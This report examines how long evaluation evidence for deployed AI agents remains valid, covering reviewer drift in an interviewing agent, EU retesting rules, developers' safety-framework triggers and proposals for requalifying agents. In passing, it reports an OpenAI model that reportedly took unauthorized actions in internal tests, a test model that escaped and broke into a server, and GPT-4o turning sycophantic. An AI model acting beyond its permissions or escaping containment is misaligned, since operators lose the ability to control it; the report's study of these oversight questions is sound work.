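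The reviewers scored 2,611 recordings in 14 batches about two weeks apart between March and August. Reviewer A scored part of every batch. Reviewer B joined on 21 May and scored about half of each batch from then on, and a third reviewer scored part of one batch. The company's code repository shows three deployments that could have changed the agent's behavior, on 12 April, 16 July and 29 July. Daily counts of support tickets are available from May.

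### How a stricter reviewer hid an improvement

Each score reflects the agent's reliability at the time, the reviewer's severity and the peculiarities of one interview. Averaging over a batch removes most of the last part but leaves the severity in:

batch average = reliability + (B's share of the batch × B's severity relative to A) + noise

In the batches they shared, B's scores were 0.79 standard deviations lower than A's. B scored 43% of the 10 August batch, which lowered that batch's average by 0.34. Between 9 May, when A did all the scoring, and 10 August, the agent's adjusted score rose by 0.48, but the raw average rose by only 0.13. Over the whole study, the adjusted index rose by 0.53, while the raw averages showed almost no trend. A manager who relied on the raw averages would have concluded that five months of engineering had not improved the agent.

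Zhang and Esposito could make this correction only because the two reviewers overlapped. If A had left on the day B arrived, they could not have told from the scores whether the reviewer was stricter or the agent was worse. As a check, they also looked at A's scores alone, which need no adjustment and show a similar upward trend. Comparing two versions of an agent therefore requires the same reviewer to score both, or reviewers whose scores can be linked through shared batches.

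A single correction for severity would not have been enough, because B's scores were 1.40 standard deviations below A's on latency but only 0.13 below on conversation structure. B also flagged fewer critical failures than A. They agreed on whether the video had frozen but not on whether a pause was too long. Staff who check the invoice agent's payments against the orders mostly record facts, so changing staff should matter less there than for an agent whose work people grade by judgment.

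When a model does the scoring, a new version of it is in effect a new reviewer. *A Diagnostic Framework and Multi-Evaluator Audit of Evaluator-Driven Preference Dynamics* (2026) describes an experiment that used a dated snapshot of GPT-4o as the judge. The effect under study was strong across eight runs in May 2026 and exactly zero in all eight runs in June. The researchers confirmed that they had used the same protocol and model name, and concluded that OpenAI must have silently updated the model. That is possible, but a fault in the experiment's own software could also produce exact zeros.

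### Movement that the change log does not explain

To see whether the deployments had changed the agent, Zhang and Esposito compared the two batches after each date with the two before, adjusting for reviewers. They did the same for 23 April, when the vendor of micro1's models launched a new version.

| Date (2026) | Event | Change in index | Change in critical failures (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
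| 12 April | Deployment | +0.20 | +4.7 |
| 23 April | Vendor launch, not adopted by micro1 | +0.02 | +4.0 |
| 16 July | Deployment | 0.00 | −0.8 |
| 29 July | Deployment | +0.12 | −0.7 |

The figures are rough because each row is based on only four batches. The p-value for the April rise in the index is 0.008 if all recordings are treated as independent, and 0.29 if recordings in the same batch are assumed to vary together.

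The vendor launch is a placebo test because Micro1 called its models by fixed version names, so a public launch should not have changed its product. A jump in scores on that date would have suggested that the vendor had switched the model anyway, or that the method finds changes where there are none. The index hardly moved, which is reassuring. The rise in critical failures is harder to interpret because the batches in this comparison overlap with those around the deployment 11 days earlier. Two vendor launches in July were too close to the 16 July deployment to test separately.

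The placebo test cannot detect an update that the vendor made on another date under the same name. A model's behavior may change even under a name that the vendor documents as a fixed snapshot. *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) reports that one component of a Claude model's bias halved between June and August 2026 under such a name, while a related component stayed exactly the same. Averaging the two components could have hidden the change.

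Most of the measured change in Zara happened between logged deployments. The largest shift in the index, 0.34, came between the batches of 21 May and 1 June, seven weeks after the last deployment. Zhang and Esposito offer three possible causes. Someone at micro1 may have changed a setting or a prompt that is not in the repository, the vendor may have updated a model, or the mix of interviews (the agent's operational profile) may have changed. Software jobs grew from 17% of interviews in March to 27% in May.

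The scoring may have contributed too, because this shift came within days of reviewer B's arrival. The adjustment was based on B always being 0.79 stricter, but the gap in the 1 June batch was only 0.53, so the adjustment made that batch look about 0.13 better than reviewer A's own scores did. Later batches had wider gaps and their scores stayed high, so the adjustment cannot explain the whole shift.

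### Calculating when a score expires

*The AI Evaluability Gap* (2026) describes evidence about AI systems as decaying at different rates until each system needs recertification. Zhang and Esposito estimate such a rate. They treat reliability as a hidden state that moves each week by a random amount, with an average of zero and a variance of q. The variances of independent moves add up, so s weeks of movement have a variance of q × s. The last evaluation also had some uncertainty of its own, with variance P₀. The total uncertainty about the agent's current reliability is therefore

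variance after s weeks = P₀ + q × s

The operator then chooses D, the size of change that would matter. The old score can no longer rule out a change of that size once the standard deviation of the forecast reaches D, which happens when P₀ + q × s = D². Solving for s gives

s = (D² − P₀) / q

Zhang and Esposito set D at 0.20, the rise in the index around the April deployment. Excluding deployments, they estimated that the index's weekly changes had a standard deviation of 0.086, so q is 0.086², or about 0.0074. Their published forecasts imply a P₀ of about 0.004. The score therefore expires after (0.04 − 0.004) / 0.0074, or about five weeks. By then, under the model, there is roughly a one in three chance that the agent's true score differs from the old estimate by more than 0.20.

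The result depends heavily on D. With the same inputs, a score could rule out a change of 0.10 for less than a week, but a change of 0.53, the total improvement over the study, for about 37 weeks. An operator has to decide how much deterioration would make it withdraw a permission before it can say how long its evidence lasts.

The model also gives the best interval between evaluations, which is √(2c / κq) when each batch is large enough to make sampling error small. Here c is the cost of a batch and κ is the weekly cost of acting on uncertain information, per unit of variance. An agent that drifts four times as fast needs evaluating twice as often. Zhang and Esposito did not calculate the interval for Zara because they did not have values for c or κ.

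Fourteen batches are too few to estimate a variance precisely. The 95% interval for the weekly movement runs from 0.041 to 0.180, which means the evidence could expire after anywhere from 21 weeks to one. More seriously, the model assumes continuous drift, but the index moved in a few steps. When Zhang and Esposito let the index jump freely in late May as well as at the deployments, the estimated weekly movement fell to zero, with an upper limit of 0.151. The evidence would never expire at zero but would expire in under two weeks at the upper limit.

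The five-week figure rests largely on one unexplained shift. It is a reasonable warning that micro1 could have misjudged its agent by a deployment-sized amount by relying on its own records, but it does not establish how long evaluation results stay valid for agents in general. Zhang and Esposito expect less unexplained change when an operator keeps its whole configuration under version control and its vendor serves dated snapshots. *The Half-Lives of Generative-AI Evidence* (2026) cautions against applying a universal penalty based on age alone, because a new model may barely change results on an easy task but cross an important threshold on a harder one.

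Critical failures changed differently from the index. Their adjusted rate rose from 2.8% in March to 6.3% in early May, then fell to 2.5% by August. Zhang and Esposito estimate that after 12 weeks without an evaluation, the uncertainty in this rate would have a standard deviation of 2.9 points, so micro1 could not have known whether the rate was near 2.5% or 6.3%.

The method would be hard to apply to the invoice agent, whose failures are so rare that most batches of 300 invoices would contain none. The company could measure drift in something more common, such as how often staff correct a draft payment, but it would then need evidence that the failure rate changes when the correction rate does.

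### One company and no comparison group

Support tickets provide some independent evidence of the improvement. From May to mid-September, interview-related tickets increased, but more slowly than interviews or technical-issue tickets, which the same users file through the same system. The ratio of interview-related tickets to technical-issue tickets fell by about 10% a month, and the ratio to interviews fell by about 7% a month. These declines may partly reflect a change in the candidates, since only some people complain after a bad interview and the share of applicants who came through referrals dropped sharply over the summer.

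The study cannot show that evaluation improved the agent. The program covered the whole service, so there were no interviews outside it for comparison, and no change log entry refers to an evaluation finding. Some critical failures may also have been recording faults, because a candidate who reconnected could start a second recording that overwrote the first.

The checklist missed at least one serious problem. On a test channel where micro1 tried out changes, the average impression score fell from 8.5 to 3.9 between spring and early summer, while the nine family scores barely changed. The problem never reached real candidates. As with the GPT-4o update, a person's general impression reflected a problem that the specific tests did not cover.

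This preliminary working paper studies a product made by micro1, where Esposito, one of its authors, is chief economist. *No Last Mile* (Ansari, Esposito and colleagues, 2026) had already argued that AI systems will keep needing paid human evaluation. Ansari is micro1's chief executive, and Zhang was also a co-author of that paper. These ties do not invalidate the measurements, several of which weaken the five-week figure, but they are a good reason to want the same analysis from an independent team at another company.

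### Other deployed agents followed over time

Other studies of working agents rarely allow the same calculation. *Building Customer Support AI Agents at 100M-User Scale* (2026) reports A/B tests of five production agents, which compare each agent with a control at one time but do not show how long the result lasts. *Learning from Unreliable Operator References* (2026) follows a customer-support agent for about five weeks after launch. In the four complete weeks, the agent's average daily automation rate stayed between 84.4% and 87.8%, above the 80.8% in the earlier A/B test. This rate measures how much work the agent took over, not whether it did the work correctly. The 0.7% critical-error rate came from the A/B test.

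*End-to-End Evaluation and Governance of an EHR-Embedded AI Agent for Clinicians* (Shah, Hines and colleagues, 2026) studies Hyperscribe, which turns recordings of medical appointments into updates to patients' charts. Over three months, error reports fell from 79% to 30% of clinicians' feedback. There were only 107 pieces of feedback and no count of errors per appointment, so the drop could reflect fewer errors, more praise, or tired users who had stopped reporting.

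Two studies tracked chat agents through more than 20 internal releases each. In *How to Dogfood Your AI Chat Agent* (Maiorano, 2026), simulated users tried to reach a goal, and their pass rate rose from about 57% to 70% in roughly two weeks of targeted fixes. Part of that gain may be specific to the scenarios that guided the fixes. Scores for answering set questions correctly did not predict whether simulated users reached their goals, and some scores on the two kinds of test moved in opposite directions over time. An agent's record on one kind of test may therefore be a poor guide to how an update affected its performance on the other. In *Automated Self-Testing as a Quality Gate* (2026), no release that passed the automated checks later needed a rollback, but the study lasted only four weeks.

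*Don't Blame the Large Language Model* (2026) comes closer to studying a true series of versions, because it tested successive releases of a coding agent's scaffold. The share of tasks solved varied around an average of 30.5% with no significant trend, but neighboring releases often differed markedly, so the average was a poor guide to any one release. Tokens used per task rose by over 70%, which made the scaffold more expensive to run.

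Evaluation results can also change abruptly for chatbots that aren't agents. *Robustness of Chatbot LLM Judgments of Presidential Actions and Hypothetical Reforms* (2026) tracked chatbots' ratings over several weeks in autumn 2026. After 25 days, most models' ratings were still closer to their own earlier ratings than to another model's same-day ratings. Mistral's drifted much further, mostly because of a single mid-month change to its system. A fixed expiry date for the results would have been too early for the other chatbots and, if it fell after that change, too late for Mistral.

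Jiang and Colditz (2026), in *Do AI Agents need Preventive Care?*, propose following many agents the way epidemiologists follow groups of people. They would treat the underlying model as an agent's genes and its accumulated work as its age, then look for behavior that precedes failures. With enough agents, researchers could estimate how often unexplained shifts happen, which Zhang and Esposito had to infer from a single agent. The analogy fails when an operator replaces the model, because people's genes do not change partway through a study.

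## When AI developers must test a new model again

micro1 had no rule to follow on how often to re-evaluate Zara. Developers of the most capable AI models do have rules about when to test again, some set by the EU and some they wrote themselves. These rules cover catastrophic risks, such as help with biological weapons or large cyberattacks, so a developer can follow them all and still release a model that makes mistakes on ordinary tasks like reading invoices. But they matter for reliability records because they set out when evidence from an earlier model can replace new tests of a later one.

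### The EU's "similarly safe or safer" models

The EU's AI Act puts extra duties on providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk. It presumes that a model belongs in this group if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (FLOP), a count of calculations. Providers can show they meet these duties by following the European Commission's voluntary *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025). A provider that signs it must assess at least four risks before putting a model on the market: loss of control, cyber offence, harmful manipulation, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

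An appendix reproduced in Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* lets the provider skip some of this work by comparing the new model with a "safe reference model". This can be a model that has been through the full assessment, was judged to have acceptable risks, and has a report on file with the EU's AI Office. It can also be any model that was on the market before the Code appeared in July 2025, so some reference models may never have had a full assessment. In both cases the provider must know the model well, which the Code assumes if the provider developed it, and must have no other reason to think its risks are unacceptable.

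The provider then compares the two models separately for each risk. The new one counts as "similarly safe or safer" if:

- the provider foresees no materially different way for the harm to come about;
- the new model scores no higher than the reference, within a negligible margin of error, on light-weight benchmarks of general capability and of the capabilities relevant to that risk;
- the provider knows of no difference in capabilities, propensities (how the model tends to behave) or safeguards that could materially increase the risk.

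The provider can ignore small capability gains that do not materially raise the risk, but must leave a wide enough margin for measurement error.

If a model meets these conditions, its provider does not need to use independent outside evaluators for that risk, give outsiders free access to study the model after release, or publish a summary of its report on the model. If the model qualifies on every risk, the provider can also skip the six-monthly report updates that the Code otherwise requires for the provider's most capable models. The provider must still run its own evaluations and send the AI Office a report that justifies the comparison.

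The old model's evidence therefore replaces outside scrutiny but not the developer's own tests. This saves considerable time, since the Code considers at least 20 business days appropriate for most evaluations. But outside scrutiny seems the wrong part to give up, because the last condition covers only differences the developer knows about, and outside evaluators are useful largely because they find what the developer has missed.

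Safety could also drift across successive models, because a model that qualified by comparison can apparently become the reference for the next one once its own assessment is complete, much as one cleared medical device can be the predicate for another. If a reference model later turns out not to be safe, the provider has six months to find a new reference or do the work it skipped.

Under the Code, a lower score on capability benchmarks also helps a model qualify as safe, even though it would be a warning to an operator like the invoice company. A new version that had become worse at reading documents could therefore pass easily. The exemption from publishing a summary could also leave customers with the least information about small updates.

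### Changes to a model already on sale

A provider that signs the Code must update its report when it has reasonable grounds to believe that its case for the model's safety no longer holds. The Code's examples of changes that can undermine that case include further training, access to more tools, more computing power when the model runs, and new ways of building it into other products. If the provider makes such a change deliberately, it must finish a new full assessment before release. It need not repeat parts of the earlier assessment that are "still appropriate", but the Code has no test for which parts qualify.

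Each report must also list the foreseeable conditions under which the safety case would fail. This is roughly the reverse of the FDA's change control plans, which list the changes a manufacturer can make to a device without getting new authorization.

Between full assessments, the provider runs lighter tests at trigger points that it chooses and justifies. It can define these points by time, training compute, stage of development, number of users or other factors. The Code covers tools and running conditions as well as training, so it applies to some scaffold changes that a rule about the model alone would miss.

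### When a modifier becomes the provider

A company that modifies someone else's model can take on a provider's legal duties. *EU AI Act unpacked 27*, a summary by the law firm Freshfields, explains that this happens if the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The European Commission assumes such a change when the modification uses more than a third of the original model's training compute. If the modifier cannot find out or estimate the original figure, the threshold is a third of 10²⁵ FLOP for a model with systemic risk and a third of 10²³ FLOP for any other.

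A modifier's duties normally cover only the modification. But a company whose changes to a systemic-risk model cross the threshold must meet all the systemic-risk obligations, according to Future of Life Institute's *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models*. The European Commission says in its *General FAQ* that it expects modifiers to become providers only in exceptional circumstances.

The threshold does not apply to the original developer. According to Orrick's *Guidelines on the Scope of the Obligation for GPAI Models* (2025), anything that developer does to a model after its large pre-training run, including fine-tuning, is part of the same model's life cycle. The developer's duties continue throughout, so the Code's update rules still apply to it.

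Compute is easy to count, but it is a poor measure of how much behavior has changed. Changes after pre-training that used relatively little compute were enough to make GPT-4o sycophantic. The invoice company would use no training compute if it rewrote the agent's instructions or switched to a new model. The one-third threshold is a reasonable way to decide who files documents with the AI Office, but it doesn't help determine whether the agent's 3,000 clean runs still count.

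### What replaced the developers' numerical triggers

The leading developers also have their own safety frameworks. Early versions tied new evaluations to effective compute, which is training compute adjusted for improvements in training methods, or to months of further training. These figures have largely disappeared:

| Developer | Earlier numerical trigger | Current trigger |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Fourfold growth in effective compute, or six months of accumulated improvements after pre-training | A risk report every three to six months, plus a separate analysis of any public model judged significantly more capable than those already analyzed |
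| OpenAI | Every doubling of effective compute | Any new or updated deployment that could plausibly reach a capability threshold whose risks existing safeguards reports do not cover |
| Google DeepMind | Sixfold growth in effective compute, or three months of fine-tuning | The first outside release of a new frontier model, then later versions with meaningful new capabilities or materially better performance |

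Anthropic's first policy, in 2023, set a three-month interval between evaluations. On its policy history page, Anthropic (2026) admits that it finished one round three days late and says the extra time produced better tests. In October 2024, the company lengthened the interval to six months because the shorter one had pushed teams to test often instead of thoroughly. The *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), comprehensively rewritten in February 2026, no longer includes the compute figure or the months of further training.

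The remaining requirements concern timing. Each Anthropic risk report covers every publicly deployed model, and some internal ones, as of a date no more than 30 days before publication. Anthropic does not publish a risk report with each release, but it also produces system cards for individual models. It must analyze an internal model within 30 days of deciding that the model poses significantly greater risks, from misalignment or automating research, than any model it has already analyzed publicly.

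The baseline for requiring a separate analysis moves as Anthropic analyzes more models, so a series of modest updates could go without a separate analysis, much as small losses can build up under the FDA's change control plans. The regular report limits this problem to about six months. Anthropic used a fixed baseline for a narrower purpose when it launched Claude Opus 4.5. It promised a sabotage risk report for every later frontier model that clearly exceeded Opus 4.5's capabilities, because ruling out dangerous abilities had come to depend on more subjective judgment than the company liked.

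The triggers in OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) may soon change, because OpenAI was rewriting the framework in August 2026, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). In May, OpenAI (2026) published a second document that explains how its practices fit California's law and the EU Code, but kept the Preparedness Framework as the foundation. Google DeepMind's triggers in the table come from version 3.0 of its framework, which Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Identification* (2025) dates to 22 September 2025.

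Dropping the numeric triggers weakened the testing requirement, because a fixed amount of further training had forced developers to test even when nobody expected a change. The current triggers mostly depend on the developer first judging that a model is more capable, which itself requires some testing. The FAA's distinction between minor and major changes is circular in the same way. Anthropic's complaint about rushed evaluations is fair, but a longer interval between evaluations would have addressed it without removing the trigger.

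### GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Astra

Two OpenAI models show that a version number is a poor guide to whether a model needs new tests. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, published on 18 August 2026, disclosed preliminary evidence that GPT-6 Astra might meet the Critical threshold for cybersecurity, the highest in the company's framework. *Path to Astra* confirmed that classification on 1 September. Two days later, OpenAI began releasing the model to selected organizations, with restricted access to its full cyber capabilities.

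Reuters relayed a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI had shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had been planned for October (*OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, September 2026). In internal tests, the model reportedly sometimes took actions that nobody had authorized.

If the report is right, the model one minor version after GPT-6 Astra failed to stay within its permissions, and an agent's reliability in this respect determines how much autonomy an operator can give it. A successful release of GPT-6 Astra would have been poor evidence of that reliability in its successor. The fault also concerned the model's propensities, so a rule that requires new tests only when capability increases might not have required the tests that found it.

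GPT-6.1 Astra did not necessarily behave worse than GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI was strengthening its monitoring, alignment and containment safeguards in August, so the later model may have faced a stricter test. Only results for both models on the same tests could show which explanation is right. The case is also unusual, since updates that pass internal tests rarely make the news.

The EU rules would treat GPT-6.1 Astra differently depending on how OpenAI made it, which the version number doesn't show. If OpenAI trained GPT-6 Astra further, the two count as one model, and OpenAI could reuse any parts of the first assessment that were still appropriate. If OpenAI made it with a new pre-training run, it is a new model and needs its own assessment.

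### Two checkpoints of Claude Mythos Preview

Even two models with the same name can give different results. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that evaluates advanced models, tested two checkpoints (states saved during development) of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. One checkpoint completed a simulated cyberattack in 3 of 10 runs and the other in 6 of 10.

The second figure is twice the first, but ten runs can detect only very large differences. The 95% interval for the true success rate runs from about 7% to 65% for 3 successes in 10, and from about 26% to 88% for 6 in 10. If both checkpoints had a true success rate of 45%, two sets of ten runs would still differ by three or more successes about a quarter of the time. Fisher's exact test, which suits small counts, gives a p-value of 0.37.

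The results are therefore too weak to show that the checkpoints differ, but they are not evidence that the checkpoints are equally dangerous. An evaluator would need about 42 runs of each checkpoint to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between true rates of 30% and 60% at the usual 5% significance level.

A developer that wants to reuse an old assessment has a harder task, because it must show that the new version is not materially more capable. If both versions have a true success rate of 30%, the developer would need about 260 runs of each to have an 80% chance of ruling out, with 95% confidence, an increase of 10 percentage points or more. Even a checkpoint that failed all ten runs could have a true success rate of about one in four.

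The Code's light-weight benchmarks avoid part of this problem, since a developer can run thousands of short questions cheaply. But a developer that relies on them is assuming that the scores reflect what a model can do in a long attack.

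## Proposals for requalifying AI agents after a change

AI developers' safety frameworks set out when a model needs new tests. A company that runs an agent also has to decide when to retest after changing the agent's prompts, tools or permissions. Researchers and engineers published several proposals for this in 2026. The most detailed comes from finance, where US federal banking agencies excluded generative and agentic AI from their model risk management guidance in April 2026.

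### Agent Reliability Profiles

*Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (Hsu, Bankhwal and colleagues, 2026) proposes a standard document, called a Profile, for each deployed agent. Hsu is a former acting Comptroller of the Currency, the official who supervises US national banks. The nonprofit MLCommons sponsors the work. The September 2026 text is a working draft for comment, and banks have not yet piloted it.

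Every Profile makes a claim of the same form, that the agent works reliably within four limits:

- its autonomy tier, from T0, where it only makes suggestions, to T4, where it acts without approval inside fixed bounds;
- its operational design domain, meaning the use case, data, customers and jurisdiction it works with, and the cost of failure;
- its permitted and prohibited classes of action, out of twelve that run from reading data to creating other agents;
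- its control envelope, the safeguards around it, such as approval steps, restricted credentials and logs.

The claim applies to one deployment, whose identity includes the model version, scaffold, tools, credentials, hosting environment, responsible owner and the period when that configuration was in force. A vendor's test results can support a bank's Profile but cannot replace it, because the bank's own settings determine what the agent can reach.

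One of the draft's examples is a coding agent at tier T2, where a person approves every material action. It may read code, run tests, draft changes and open pull requests (requests for a person to merge changes into the main code). It may not merge, deploy or access secrets. It must also meet several "floors", pass-or-fail conditions that good average results cannot offset, such as attempting no catastrophic action during testing.

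The tier depends on how people behave as well as on the settings. If the logs show that staff approve everything by reflex, the agent counts as T3, where it handles the whole task and asks for help only when it is uncertain or a predefined hazard arises. A company can check this by inserting harmless but wrong proposals and counting how many the reviewers catch. This test is important for any agent with a good record, because a long run of sound work encourages staff to stop looking closely, and a T2 claim can then lapse without any change to the software.

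### When a Profile lapses

Each Profile carries an invalidation list, which separates changes that void it from changes that call for partial retesting and changes that have no effect. According to Hsu and colleagues, these changes ordinarily void a Profile:

- expansion to a new operational design domain;
- a more consequential class of action;
- removal of a critical control;
- new access;
- new paths by which agents can delegate work to each other;
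- a change of model or scaffold that "can alter tested behavior".

The last item is as broad as the nuclear rule on changes that create the possibility of a new malfunction, because any new model and most prompt edits can alter behavior. In the draft's example of a bank's payments agent, a vendor ships a new model version, the bank suspends the Profile until it has retested the agent, and the governance committee sees the suspension in its inventory the same day.

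Partial retesting is the least developed part of the proposal. Hsu and colleagues do not specify which changes need only a partial retest, and they list this as a question for further research. Their assurance levels offer a starting point. A bank can support each of the four limits at Level 1 (its own documents), Level 2 (its own tests) or Level 3 (tests by an independent assessor), and the Profile's headline level is the lowest of the four. A bank that changed the model could plausibly keep its evidence about credentials and repeat the tests of the agent's behavior at the edge of its domain. If it skipped those tests and relied on its own documents instead, the headline level would drop to 1.

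Profiles also expire. In both of the draft's worked examples, the Profile lasts one month or until a material change, whichever comes first. An expiry date protects against unnoticed changes, which an invalidation list cannot catch. This is close to the five weeks that Zhang and Esposito estimated for their interviewing agent, but Hsu and colleagues do not derive the one-month figure from data. They also mention a stricter option, in which a Profile lapses every few days or weeks unless the owner reasserts or retests it. Reasserting a Profile adds evidence only if the owner has new results.

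### Inheriting guarantees from a shared platform

Large banks increasingly build agents on a common internal platform. BNY reports that 20,000 employees are building agents on its platform, Eliza. Preparing a full Profile for each agent would be expensive. A fault in the platform would also affect all the agents at once, but it would not show up in any single Profile.

Hsu and colleagues propose a separate Profile for the platform. It claims that no agent on the platform can exceed a stated autonomy tier without a defined approval step, take actions outside a stated set, or reach data it is not authorized to see. A single counterexample refutes the claim. The platform's software must enforce these limits, because a written policy is not enough. Each hosted agent's Profile cites the platform's Profile and inherits its controls. A bank could pay for one independent assessment of the platform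 and generate most of the agents' Profiles automatically at Level 1.

The platform's Profile is the part of the evidence most likely to remain valid after a model update, because it does not cover whether any agent does good work. If the platform has no tool for moving money, a new model cannot use the platform to move money. A more capable model may still find a gap that its predecessor never tried. Hsu and colleagues themselves cite news coverage of an OpenAI test model that escaped and broke into a company's server in July 2026.

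With inheritance, a failure of the platform's claim also voids every Profile that relies on it, and the draft lists this concentration of risk among its limitations. A platform must track which agents depend on which components, so that an update to one tool affects only the Profiles that rely on that tool. A material change to the platform itself still voids every Profile that relies on the platform's claim. A bank would have to decide in advance which components count as the platform and which as tools, because this choice determines whether an update affects five agents or thousands.

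### Suspension at every model release

*Recursive Governance* (Narayanan and Nagaraj, 2026) is also written for financial institutions, but its rule is simpler. When the provider releases a new model version, the institution immediately suspends the affected agent, discards its monitoring baseline and revalidates it. The paper allows no waivers for agents in the top two of its three risk tiers.

The baseline is an average of the reasoning the agent writes out before it acts. Software converts each sample into a vector, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and averages the vectors. During service, the software compares this baseline with the average of the agent's most recent samples. A gap above a set threshold prompts a human review, and a gap above one and a half times the threshold takes the agent offline. A new model may word its reasoning differently, so the old baseline no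 longer works as a comparison.

Revalidation requires at least 500 samples of reasoning for the riskiest agents, 200 for the middle tier and 50 for the lowest. People need to review only a tenth of them. If reviewers approve all 50 samples they read for a top-tier agent, the institution can be 95% confident only that unacceptable reasoning affects at most about 1 run in 17. Agents must also pass behavioral tests, including attempts to manipulate them with malicious instructions, but the framework does not require enough testing to support a claim like the invoice agent's 1 in 1,000.

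The rule leaves little doubt about whether a new model matters, but the institution must find out that it has been released. The software checks the provider's current version hourly for the top tier, daily for the middle tier and weekly for the lowest, so a low-tier agent could run on a new model for up to a week. The check would miss an unannounced update that kept the same version name. The drift monitor might catch it, although Narayanan and Nagaraj acknowledge that a model's written reasoning does not always accurately describe how it reached an answer.

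Under the proposal, editing the system prompt also counts as a model change and triggers the same validation. The software compares a digital fingerprint of the prompt in use with that of the registered prompt and suspends the agent if they differ.

New tools get less attention: they raise an agent's risk score, but the framework has no stated rule that adding one must trigger revalidation. The score is 0.6 × (impact × autonomy) + 0.4 × (tool score), and an agent leaves the lowest tier at 15.2 points. Suppose the coding agent rates 5 out of 10 for impact, 2 out of 5 for autonomy and 3.5 for its tools, giving 7.4 points. A tool that makes irreversible changes adds 2 points, so the agent stays in the lowest tier unless its owner also raises the other ratings. Narayanan and Nagaraj limited the weight of tools so that dozens of harmless ones could not push an agent into a high tier, but this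 also reduces the effect of one dangerous tool.

The evidence for the monitor is a simulation of 17 agents that used artificial vectors and no language model. The monitor passed all ten agents whose reasoning had not changed and flagged all seven with a large artificial drift. This is a fair check of the calculation but does not establish that a shift in a real agent's written reasoning predicts failures.

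### Reopening only what an update touches

*When benchmark inferences do not compose* describes an approach that takes less work. It treats the case for using an AI system as a chain of steps, such as the step from test questions to real drafts and the step from those drafts to documents that a person has reviewed. For each step, the evaluator records the system, the population of cases, the operating conditions, the outcome and the period. The evaluator also lists in advance the events that will require re-examining the step. After an update, the evaluator re-examines only the steps whose system, conditions or assumptions have changed.

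In the paper's invented example, a law firm tests a research assistant on 200 requests. The assistant's drafts have a substantive defect in 38 cases, but only one memo is still defective after lawyers review the drafts. The upper confidence limit on the final defect rate is 2.35%, below the firm's 3% tolerance, so the firm can support this use of the current version. The same claim about a later model is "unresolved" until the firm tests that model. If the provider will not let the firm freeze a version or find out what changed, the firm should authorize a narrower use or attach conditions.

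The approach depends on correctly identifying which evidence an update doesn't affect. An update can change what share of errors human review catches, even when the same people follow the same instructions. In the paper's counterexample, two systems make different kinds of error, so reviewers catch most of one system's mistakes but fewer of the other's.

The coding agent could have the same problem. Suppose reviewers catch 95% of obvious bugs and 50% of subtle ones. The old model puts a bug in 10% of its pull requests, and 90% of those bugs are obvious, so about 1% of pull requests pass review with a bug. The new model puts a bug in only 5%, but 80% of those bugs are subtle, so about 2% pass review with a bug. The company should therefore measure its reviewers' performance again whenever it changes the model.

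### Records that follow the agent's identity

Proposals that attach the record to the agent's name or account handle a model change worst. *Progressive Trust (PT) for Agentic AI Governance Systems* (Sato, 2026) describes a system for earned autonomy. The document is an Internet-Draft, a working paper submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force, a standards body. It is not an adopted standard, and it expires in March 2027.

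The system scores each agent from 0 to 1 on five questions:

- Does its stated confidence match what happens?
- Does it ask for help at the right times?
- Does it achieve its goals?
- Does it avoid actions that it later has to reverse?
- Does it adapt when the system refuses an action?

A new agent starts at 0.5. The system recommends giving it more authority once it has at least 20 scored sessions, high scores on all five questions, no declining trend and no serious recent failure. A person must approve every increase, but operators can make some reductions automatic.

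Even if an agent completed all twenty sessions without a failure, that would show with 95% confidence only that it fails in at most about 1 session in 7. The draft's scoring is also inconsistent. Its own illustration gives an agent that reversed one action in 47 a precision score of 0.90, but its formula gives 0.57.

Scores move back towards 0.5 when an agent is inactive, with half-lives of 30 to 60 days. An agent with an effectiveness score of 0.90 would fall to 0.70 after 30 idle days even if nothing about it had changed, but would still have 0.90 the morning after its operator replaced its model. Sato lists four events that update a score (the end of a session, decay, a change to the scoring parameters and a rebuild of the record), and a change of model is not one of them. An operator could register the new version as a new agent, but it would start at 0.5 with none of its predecessor's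 evidence.

Blockchain registries have a similar weakness. ERC-8004, a standard proposed for Ethereum in August 2025, identifies each agent by a token and lets clients post feedback and validators post test results about it. The token's owner can update the agent's description without changing its identity, so feedback on the old model stays attached after a switch to a new one.

### Five changes to one coding agent

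Suppose the coding agent from the Profile example has worked well for six months, and the company running it is considering five changes. The company could move the agent to a new model version, add a line to the prompt asking for shorter explanations, or give it a read-only tool for searching internal documents. It could also let the agent merge its own changes without approval, or assign it to another internal codebase that was not in the original assessment. Where a proposal has no explicit rule, the table gives the most natural reading of its general principles.

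| Change | Hsu and colleagues | Narayanan and Nagaraj | *When benchmark inferences do not compose* | Sato |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New model version | Profile suspended until retest | Agent suspended until it passes full validation | New evidence needed on the agent's code; test tasks and scoring rules reusable | Scores carry over |
| Edited prompt | Profile void if the edit can alter tested behavior | Full validation | New evidence needed on whatever the edit could affect | Scores carry over |
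| Added read-only tool | Void if the company judges the change material; otherwise perhaps a partial retest | Higher risk score; no stated retest | New evidence needed on tasks where the agent can use the tool | Scores carry over |
| Merging without approval | Void; the agent needs a new Profile | Higher risk score, and more validation samples if the tier rises | Evidence on drafts stands; evidence on reviewed code no longer applies | Scores support the request; a person decides |
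| New codebase | Outside the claim; separate assessment needed | No stated trigger; the drift monitor may react | Old evidence stands for the old codebase; new sample needed for the new one | Scores carry over, unless the operator keeps separate records |

The prompt edit is the hardest case to judge by intuition. A similar instruction caused the 3% drop that weeks of testing on Claude Code had missed. Fully validating every edit seems excessive for a company that changes its prompts daily, but treating such an edit as cosmetic would be a mistake.

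An old record is most useful when the change is giving the agent permission to merge, since the model and the tasks stay the same. But six months of clean merged code reflects the work of both the agent and its reviewers. In the law firm example, the defect rate would be 19% without review instead of 0.5%. The company should therefore count the errors in the agent's pull requests before anyone corrected them.

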